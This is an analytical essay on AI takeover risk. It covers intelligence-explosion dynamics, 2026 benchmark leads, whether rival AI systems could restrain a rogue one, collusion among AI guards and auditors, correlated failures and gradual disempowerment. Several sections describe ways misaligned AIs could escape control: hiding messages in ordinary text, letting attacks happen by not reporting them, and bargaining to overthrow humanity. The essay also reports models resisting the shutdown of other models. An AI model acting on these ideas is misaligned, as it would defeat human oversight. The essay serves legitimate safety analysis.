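Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, describes how followers might catch up with the leader. They may make a breakthrough, work out the leader's methods from leaks, or gain ground when the leader's research brings diminishing returns. They also need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to build than the power to dominate. Wu gives the example of the United States, which had the atomic bomb first but did not gain control of the world.

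Bostrom answers, as Wu also reports, that a rival that knows about a better approach still needs time to switch to it. At the tenfold pace, each month spent switching sets the rival back ten months of ordinary progress. The atomic bomb may also be a poor guide, because the first explosion came seven years after the discovery of fission, while a company can start using better software almost at once.

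Theft is the quickest way to catch up, since a model's weights are only data. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But the thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and the leader keeps improving its own. If the stolen model is misaligned, the thief's copies may also have the same goals as the originals. All the copies would then count as one system, running on the thief's chips as well as the leader's, and the theft would not have created a rival.

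### Can better software alone cause an explosion?

The tenfold pace in these examples could come from AI speeding up its own progress through better software. Most recent work examines whether this could happen while the number of chips stays fixed, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Eth and Davidson analysed this possibility in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, and later papers have built on their approach.

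Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a simple version. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour:

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much more progress extra researchers bring. If AI does all the research, better software provides more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β, or r, is called the returns to research. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

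Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

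This depends on r staying at that level and on nothing else slowing progress. Two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to chips. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because growth models usually cap λ at 1 on the grounds that researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

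A more basic problem is that A combines two kinds of progress, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The simpler models, which combine the two, imply that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

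In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and just 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. That share ranges from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that progress.

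The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. In the standard equations, an r above 1 makes progress approach infinity by a certain date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it is less extreme. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model after its main run. If every round took three months, a leader with a three-month lead would be one generation ahead, and its advantage would depend on how much better each generation was than the last.

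### Do experiments need too many chips?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the number of AI researchers multiplies while the chips for experiments do not, most of them may be left waiting for chips. Whether this happens depends on how well more thinking can make up for less testing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' salaries. If the elasticity is 2.58, companies respond by using about six times as much compute per researcher. If it is zero, they keep the same ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. Plenty of thinking can compensate for scarce chips if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. In the second case, an explosion driven by software alone would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which is unlikely.

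*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is 2.58 using total research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, under the assumption that experiments must grow along with the largest models. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the cost of one experiment at the scale of the largest models rose faster than salaries.

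Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, and the second estimate depends partly on that number.

The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but other methods help only at large scale. More efficient software alone does not solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the large models by the same proportion.

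*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks besides experiments, including shortages of human labour, data, and the compute needed to train models and to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli's model omits the compute for training and experiments, so its 49% is too high if either is a serious constraint. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that the outside world slows AI down. For example, a self-driving car has to fail on real roads before it can learn from its failures. This would slow a leader in robotics more than a leader in programming, where a computer can check the result in seconds.

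### What would this mean for a leader with a tenth of the chips?

A company can't greatly increase its share of the world's chips within a few months, so a sudden advantage would have to come mainly from software. The table below applies Chan and colleagues' formula to a leader with a three-month lead and a tenth of the world's AI chips, keeping their β and first doubling time and changing only r. Everyone else uses the follower's software, which follows the same path three months behind. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as everyone else's, so its chips do about 15% of the world's AI work.

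| Returns to research (r) | Time until the leader's software has doubled nine times | Leader's software compared with the follower's | Leader's share of all AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39, the average used by Chan and colleagues | 17 months | 14 times as good | 61% |
| 1.07, Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency | 34 months | 2 times | 18% |
| 1, steady progress | 41 months | 1.6 times | 15% |
| 0.7, near the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges | 108 months | 1.1 times | 11% |

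With r at 1.39, a company with a tenth of the chips does more AI work than the rest of the world combined. There is still an explosion by the usual definition when r is 1.07, but after almost three years the leader does less than a fifth of the AI work. So even if progress feeds on itself, one developer won't necessarily pull away from the others. Much depends on whether r is just above 1 or well above it.

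The table may understate the leader's advantage, because it treats better software as more workers of the same quality. If a few brilliant researchers can do work that no number of mediocre ones can, the leader gains more than its share of the work suggests. The table overstates the advantage if experiments are the bottleneck. In that case the leader has many more ideas than it can test, its progress depends mainly on how many chips it has, and a slower rival with more chips may overtake it.

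### How far apart are the leading developers now?

The theory that a small lead becomes permanent has influential supporters. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it part of the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. They also quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

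So far, leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

The newest measurements show a close race as well. These are the scores of each company's best model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models:

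| Developer | 27 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The October scores come from Artificial Analysis' launch of the index's fifth version (2026), and the November scores come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In three weeks, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from one point to three, while its lead over Google shrank from eight to five. Small changes mean little, since the same model, Opus 5.5, went from 58 to 59 between the two dates.

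Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, so two points on such an index are worth roughly a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend predicted. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, the closest Google had come to the top since February. The eight-point gap between the two models is equivalent to about four months, and Google has since released a stronger model.

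Which system leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models on tasks from chip design, biology, finance and other valuable fields, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A single ranking can hide a lead in AI research, the kind that matters most here.

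In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, found the top four companies within 25 points of each other on a scale based on people's votes on which of two answers is better. A 25-point gap means people prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time.

None of this shows one developer steadily pulling away. The investor pitch still fits the evidence in one respect, because the leading companies are mostly the same as before and outsiders have not caught up. Chinese models, for instance, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

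These small gaps also come from a period when people still do much of the research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. But automation is advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. If the gains pass that threshold, a gap of the same few months could matter much more than it does today.

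### Stronger models inside the companies

Public tests mostly cover models that companies have released. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI's data lists one example, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without an overall score.

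If only the leader holds back a stronger model, its real lead is larger than its published models suggest. If its rivals hold back stronger models too, the real gap could be larger or smaller. Changes in the rankings may depend as much on when companies release models as on how good their research is.

An intelligence explosion would make this harder to judge. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Outsiders also lack most of the data needed to estimate r better, such as how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. A developer could therefore gain a large lead in research while its released models looked only slightly better than everyone else's.

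## Would other AI systems stop it?

A system that turned against people might face other AI systems of about the same ability. If those systems could reliably stop it, one misaligned system would not be enough for catastrophe, even if it could cause one in a world without rivals.

### The case for a balance of power

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of this argument to TIME in January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter, better AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with violent people. He described this as "my good AI against your bad AI". He therefore wanted companies to publish their models, because he expected openness to speed up progress so much that people with bad intentions would always trail behind.

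The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. But American police can cope with armed civilians because no civilian has nearly as much force as the police and army combined. The outcome depends on how much stronger the defenders are, and LeCun assumes that they will be stronger.

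That assumption is reasonable for criminals, who will probably have fewer chips and older models than the big companies. It is much less safe for accidents, because the model that goes wrong may be the leading company's best one. LeCun thinks this is unlikely, since people set an AI's goals and nobody would want to buy one built to dominate. But the usual worry is that a model will pick up goals in training that nobody chose.

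Other supporters of a balance of power do not rely on any of the systems being good. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, hopes that many AI systems with different goals could restrain one another as the branches of the United States government do. The branches do not have to be virtuous for this to work, as long as each wants to stop the others from taking its power. But a constitution protects citizens partly because they vote and because officials have to live under the laws they make. Without those protections, a stable balance among AI systems might still leave humans as powerless as Carlsmith's chimpanzees.

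In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes how AI systems could check one another while people stay in charge. Developers would train some systems to criticise other systems' plans, audit their behaviour at random and examine their internal workings. Others would only find and patch security flaws. A general-purpose system with a harmful goal might notice a flaw and hide it to exploit later. A system rewarded only for reporting flaws has much less reason to wait, especially if a competing system might report the flaw first.

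Karnofsky sees two ways AI auditors could fail. They might side with the systems they audit, or the arguments between them and those systems might become too hard for people to judge. He compares the second problem to an eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of lying and has to work out who is right.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes avoiding the problem by building a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a limited job, such as translation or engineering design. Services would also develop new services, so the whole collection could become extremely capable without a single agent running everything.

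He argues that people can readily prevent such systems from colluding. They can give the same problem to several differently built systems and have others criticise the answers, so that any one honest critic can expose a deception. They can also tell each system only what its task requires and start it afresh each time, with no memory of earlier tasks or of any agreement to collude.

These measures are expensive and inconvenient. Companies now sell agents with long memories and wide access to customers' files because those features make the agents useful. Drexler's design may well be safer, but somebody would have to persuade or force developers to adopt it. He also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, so a world with those services would still need defences.

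Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on those defences in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and prefer those that do not concentrate power. His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, secure software and tools for checking facts. He wants these to keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This makes his proposal the most robust of them, since an air filter works even if nobody has solved alignment.

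### What the defenders need

AI defenders can protect people from a hostile AI system only if four conditions hold. The defenders must be about as capable as the attacker. They must be reliably aligned, at least in the sense that they will fight it. People must have deployed them in time, with access to whatever they are supposed to protect. And attack must not be so much easier than defence that an equally capable defender loses.

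The last condition determines whether having many systems is a good thing. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. The table compares two worlds. In the first, a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. In the second, misaligned systems can cause one only if they are in the majority and work together.

| Number of systems | Chance of catastrophe if one misaligned system is enough | Chance of catastrophe if it takes a majority |
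|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

So spreading powerful AI widely, as LeCun advises, greatly reduces the risk if defence is easy and greatly increases it if attack is easy. The figures also assume that faults in different systems are independent. If all the systems had the same fault because their developers had trained them in the same way, every figure in the table would be 10%.

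### Attack and defence in software

Attackers and defenders both already use AI heavily in software security. Security researchers recorded more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before.

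Some defenders are keeping up, but others are far behind. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some of the reports may have been recent and some repairs may not have reached the list.

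Software flaws are now easy to find, but people are slow to check the reports, write repairs that don't break anything else, and install them on every machine. A friendly AI can greatly speed up the checking and the writing, but installation often depends on a hospital or a water company that has not updated its computers for years.

Defenders also have to be extremely thorough. Imagine a network with 100 serious flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains:

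| Share of flaws that the defender is expected to fix first | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

This makes the attacker's job look easier than it usually is, because real attackers often need several flaws in a row and may set off an alarm on the way. Defenders also own the code, can search it before releasing it, and never have to fix the same flaw twice, so in the long run AI might make software much safer. The dangerous period is when AI can find flaws faster than people repair them, and the 2026 figures suggest that it has begun.

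### Attack and defence in biology

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that friendly AI may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, an AI secretly prepares an attack and then releases a highly contagious and lethal virus. Even superintelligent systems on humanity's side would learn of the attack only after it had started.

*d/acc* describes a hopeful scenario, a fictional pandemic in 2042. Researchers publish the virus's sequence within a day or so, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air, and about 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the disease has disappeared.

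A simple calculation shows when this would work. An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that the number would be 3 without any defences, that filtering halves it, and that the 60% who follow the advice each pass on 60% fewer infections:

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

The epidemic dies out, but only narrowly. Measles infects about 15 people per case in a population without immunity. With a virus that contagious, the same defences reduce the number to 4.8, and the epidemic keeps growing. An attacker that could design viruses would presumably aim for one about this contagious, or one that leaves people infectious for a long time while they feel well.

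A virus could also spread faster than people can be vaccinated. If cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. A friendly AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories still have to make it, nurses have to give it and people's bodies have to respond. The attacker only has to make a small amount of virus, which then copies itself.

A defending AI as intelligent as the attacker helps less in biology than in software, where it can copy a repair to a million machines overnight. Biological defence depends mostly on equipment that people have installed beforehand. Good ventilation makes a building harder to attack with any airborne virus, including one nobody has thought of yet, but most buildings don't have it and refitting them would take years.

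### No defender of equal ability

Bengio partly agrees with LeCun. He thinks a large and varied set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help people counter a rogue one, but he worries most about a scenario in which no such systems exist. In that scenario, somebody discovers a better algorithm, runs it on the huge amounts of data and compute that already exist, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. Handling it would be like handling dynamite, so he wants a committee following rigorous procedures to decide even what people ask the system in its first tests.

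A jump like this would create the long lag that lets the first system win in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, even if the leading models had been close together until then.

A developer could use copies of the new system to guard it, but this is a poor safeguard because the copies may have the same goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats collusion between copies of one system, or between a system and its improved versions, as particularly important for this reason. An older model is easier to trust, but the new system could fool it more easily. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests combining many weaker systems with different limitations, so that a deceptive system would have to fool all of them and not just the people in charge.

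The best answer to Bengio is that defences prepared in advance do not require a defender as capable as the attacker. A flaw repaired last year stays repaired when a much cleverer attacker arrives. Drexler argued in an exchange with Yudkowsky that people could use specialised AI systems to design defences and test them in mock attacks before any stronger system exists. The defenders would move first and could commit far more resources than a newly built system could obtain.

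There may not be enough time to build defensive technology. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his proposal came from people who thought human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three. They told him that defensive technology might be enough if people had half a century to build it, but that with so little time, people also had to slow down the dangerous work.

His reply largely accepts the criticism. He would first make people legally liable for harm done by AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give those owners a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip might need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.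 The signatures would authorize all the chips together, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and spare another's.

### If only AI can restrain AI

Suppose that the defenders do exist and are strong enough. Carlsmith, whose four kinds of decisive strategic advantage include one for groups that can coordinate, thinks this may only move the danger from one system to several. His argument goes as follows:

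1. At some point, somebody will build an AI agent, A, so powerful that only other powerful AI agents, B, C and D, can stop it from being able to take over.
2. People will therefore rely on B, C and D to restrain A.
3. Together, the four agents will have enough power to take over.
4. If they can also coordinate, people are safe only as long as they do not all choose to.

Carlsmith considers the first step likely but not certain. People could make it false, or at least delay it, by strengthening defences that do not depend on AI agents. The third step is stronger than it may look. If A would win without opposition from B, C and D, they only have to let the attack happen, for example by not reporting what they see.

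The number of guards that must fail before A can attack depends on how many more there are than are needed to stop it. Suppose each of the three guards has an independent 10% chance of letting A attack. If any one of them could stop A alone, all three must fail, which has a 0.1% chance. If it takes all three to stop A, a single failure is enough, and the chance is about 27%. This favours having more guards than necessary, built by different people in different ways so that they are less likely to fail together.

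The argument can fail at the fourth step, because a group with enough power to take over may still be unable to agree to use it. The armed forces of most countries could overthrow their governments, but a plot needs officers who can find one another, talk in secret and trust that the rest will act. Carlsmith points out that AI guards may have no way to communicate unobserved. He thinks too few people study how AI systems coordinate, and that preventing coordination may be an important line of defence while AI is only somewhat more capable than humans. He expects this to be difficult with much more capable systems that work in ways people can't follow.

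AI systems may coordinate without planning to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they might learn to collude simply because it is profitable, even if their developers didn't intend it. The standard worry is that pricing programs could learn that they all earn more by keeping prices high. Similarly, an AI auditor might learn that it gets better results when it overlooks certain faults in the systems it audits and they overlook its faults. In experiments, AI models have already acted against their instructions in order to keep other models from being shut down.

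### Would rival systems conspire or fight?

Even if AI systems could conspire, they might choose not to. Two misaligned systems with different goals have no loyalty to each other, and each has a reason to take the other's chips. Some people therefore hope to set such systems against each other, so that any system planning an attack would risk another reporting it.

Yudkowsky considers it naive to expect other AI systems to stop a dangerous one. If twenty systems much smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, even if their goals differed. Each would predict what the others would do and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Humans could not join because they could not predict the systems well enough, and the systems would have no reason to give humans a share of the gains.

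The opposing view is that nearly all such systems would want power and resources, so each would threaten the others. Any alliance would last only until one member became strong enough to betray the others, and a member that expected to be betrayed might do better to side with humans. According to a comment under the essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, AI systems with at least some concern for people would naturally form a coalition around that concern. The misaligned systems might then form a second coalition out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War.

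AI systems with conflicting goals could still make a deal. If two systems each want the whole universe, both would rather have an even chance of getting it than be switched off by humans. They would refuse these terms only if each cared as much about the other's failure as about its own success. The possibility of a later betrayal makes the deal less attractive but perhaps still better than being switched off.

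A small example shows what the choice depends on. Two systems consider overthrowing humanity and dividing everything equally. The plan has an 80% chance of success, and each system sees a 25% chance that the other will then cheat it out of its half. If failure leaves it with nothing, conspiring is worth this share of everything:

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30

For a system to prefer reporting the plot to joining it, people would have to offer it a reward worth more than 30% of all resources, and it would have to believe them. If the systems could prove to each other that they would not cheat, the figure would rise to 40%. But if the plot had only a 10% chance of success, joining it would be worth less than 4% of all resources, and a modest reward would be enough. A system that could achieve its goal with a small, secure share of resources would be even easier to persuade.

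Setting AI systems against each other is most likely to work while people are still strong enough to defeat a conspiracy. The number of systems matters too. If a plot needs twenty independent members and each has a 5% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that none informs is only 36%. Twenty copies of one model, however, might all make the same choice.

The least certain part is how far the systems could trust one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reviews several ways they might establish trust. They could inspect each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that each knew what the others would decide. They might also agree to build a new AI that combined all their goals, then hand their resources over to it. Today, even a model's developers cannot read its goals from its weights, so proving honesty by showing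 code is at best a future possibility.

The same essay also makes a simpler argument that needs no exotic technology. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet him, and between his visits, the nation he approached hints at his offer to gain an advantage in other negotiations. Its rival learns of the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations end up sharing the land, despite having no loyalty to each other. The tribe loses because it rarely takes part in the negotiations.

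This analogy is persuasive for systems that talk to each other thousands of times faster than people can follow, but less so for those of 2026. The two nations in the story brought their own weapons and food, whereas AI systems run in buildings that people own, on electricity that people supply. Their owners can record their messages, change their training or replace them with another model. The tribe never had such control over the colonisers. People will keep it only if they don't let the systems they are trying to restrain handle the monitoring and maintenance and decide which models to run.

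Yudkowsky and Drexler are closer on this than they first appear, and disagree mainly about how much protection people can build with AI they can still control before somebody builds AI that is beyond their control. Yudkowsky grants that people could probably keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but he doubts that they could use those systems to stop much stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler thinks they could, because systems safe enough to control may already be good enough at engineering and planning to build strong defences.

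## Can many systems cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone?

People could also lose control to AI systems that are each too weak to take over and never plan to. Carlsmith points out that the harmful behaviour of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. He considers a permanent loss of human power to many systems just as catastrophic as a loss to one. He thinks humans would be in a shaky position if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth.

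One system may therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe without being necessary for one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists takeover by a misaligned system, a slow build-up of damage to society and a gradual handover of power to well-behaved AI as separate risks. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Even if rival systems would stop any lone attacker, they might still harm society without attacking anyone.

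### Systems that fail together

Engineers often make a system reliable by adding backups, which works only if the backups fail at different times. Suppose five AI systems watch a power grid, each misses 10% of dangerous faults, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same fault one time in 100,000. But if a shared weakness makes them all miss the same 2% of faults, at least one fault in 50 goes unnoticed, 2,000 times as many. Adding a hundred more systems with the same weakness would not catch those faults.

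Systems built on the same model are the most likely to share weaknesses. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), different models can share them too, because developers use similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training data. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable flaws may pass unnoticed from the large model to every small one.

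*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a simple experiment in which copies of a model got less done because they all made the same choice. Nine agents had to choose between two resources, A and B, and could have completed eight jobs by splitting up. They all received the same prompt, with evidence that A was working again, and could not see one another's choices. In each of the 24 runs of one version with Anthropic's Haiku model, every agent chose A, so the group completed six jobs and left B idle.

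The evidence about models from different companies is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The method almost guarantees a high correlation, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on questions where yes and no were equally common.

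Other research gives better reason for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes, which also affects using one model to judge another's work. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, among AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If this holds outside finance, buying AI from several companies will protect people less as the models improve.

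Trading programs also failed together before today's AI. In the "flash crash" of 2010, programs that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Prices recovered the same day, so the harm was limited. For a catastrophe, systems would have to fail together in a way people can't undo, for example if several countries' missile-warning systems misread the same event. A catastrophe could also happen if similar training gave many companies' systems the same harmful goal. Carlsmith's two "correlation" kinds of strategic advantage involve this danger.

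*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment fund run by 21 AI agents that use different methods. If all of them run on one model, their different methods may still lead them to the same bet. The paper recommends mixing models and adding conventional programs that do not rely on a language model for their calculations. Adding conventional programs looks more reliable, because the best models seem to make similar errors. A conventional program or a mechanical switch also has faults, but they are unlikely to be the ones the models share.

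### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that doesn't require anything to malfunction. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they can't neglect people completely. This second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people.

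In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI does the work, this income stops unless governments replace it. States would also need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not depend on their consent.

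Competition could cause this even if most people opposed it. Suppose that companies which leave their main decisions to AI begin with 10% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while the rest keep humans in charge and grow by 3%. The AI-run companies would have half the economy after about 33 years, even if no company changed its policy. If they grew by 20% a year, it would take about 14 years.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They would have given up their economic power over the government in return for its promise to keep paying. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

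Norway offers a more hopeful reading of the comparison with oil states. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

A loss of influence can also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss whoever decides. The danger grows when they lose the skills, information or legal powers they would need to take back control of those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be as bad as extinction, for example if AI-run industries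 outbid people for land and energy.

There is little direct evidence that this has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found some in which the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In data from user feedback, signs that conversations might weaken users' judgement became more common over time, for unknown reasons. These findings concern individuals' reliance on AI and do not show that people are losing political power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might no longer be able to build the chip factories and power stations that this progress requires.

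Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Most of these measures cost money, so companies would have reason to evade them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind others. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

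### Ability spread across many agents

The most capable AI might also be a network that nobody set out to build. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise from many agents that each lack general intelligence. They call the result a "patchwork AGI".

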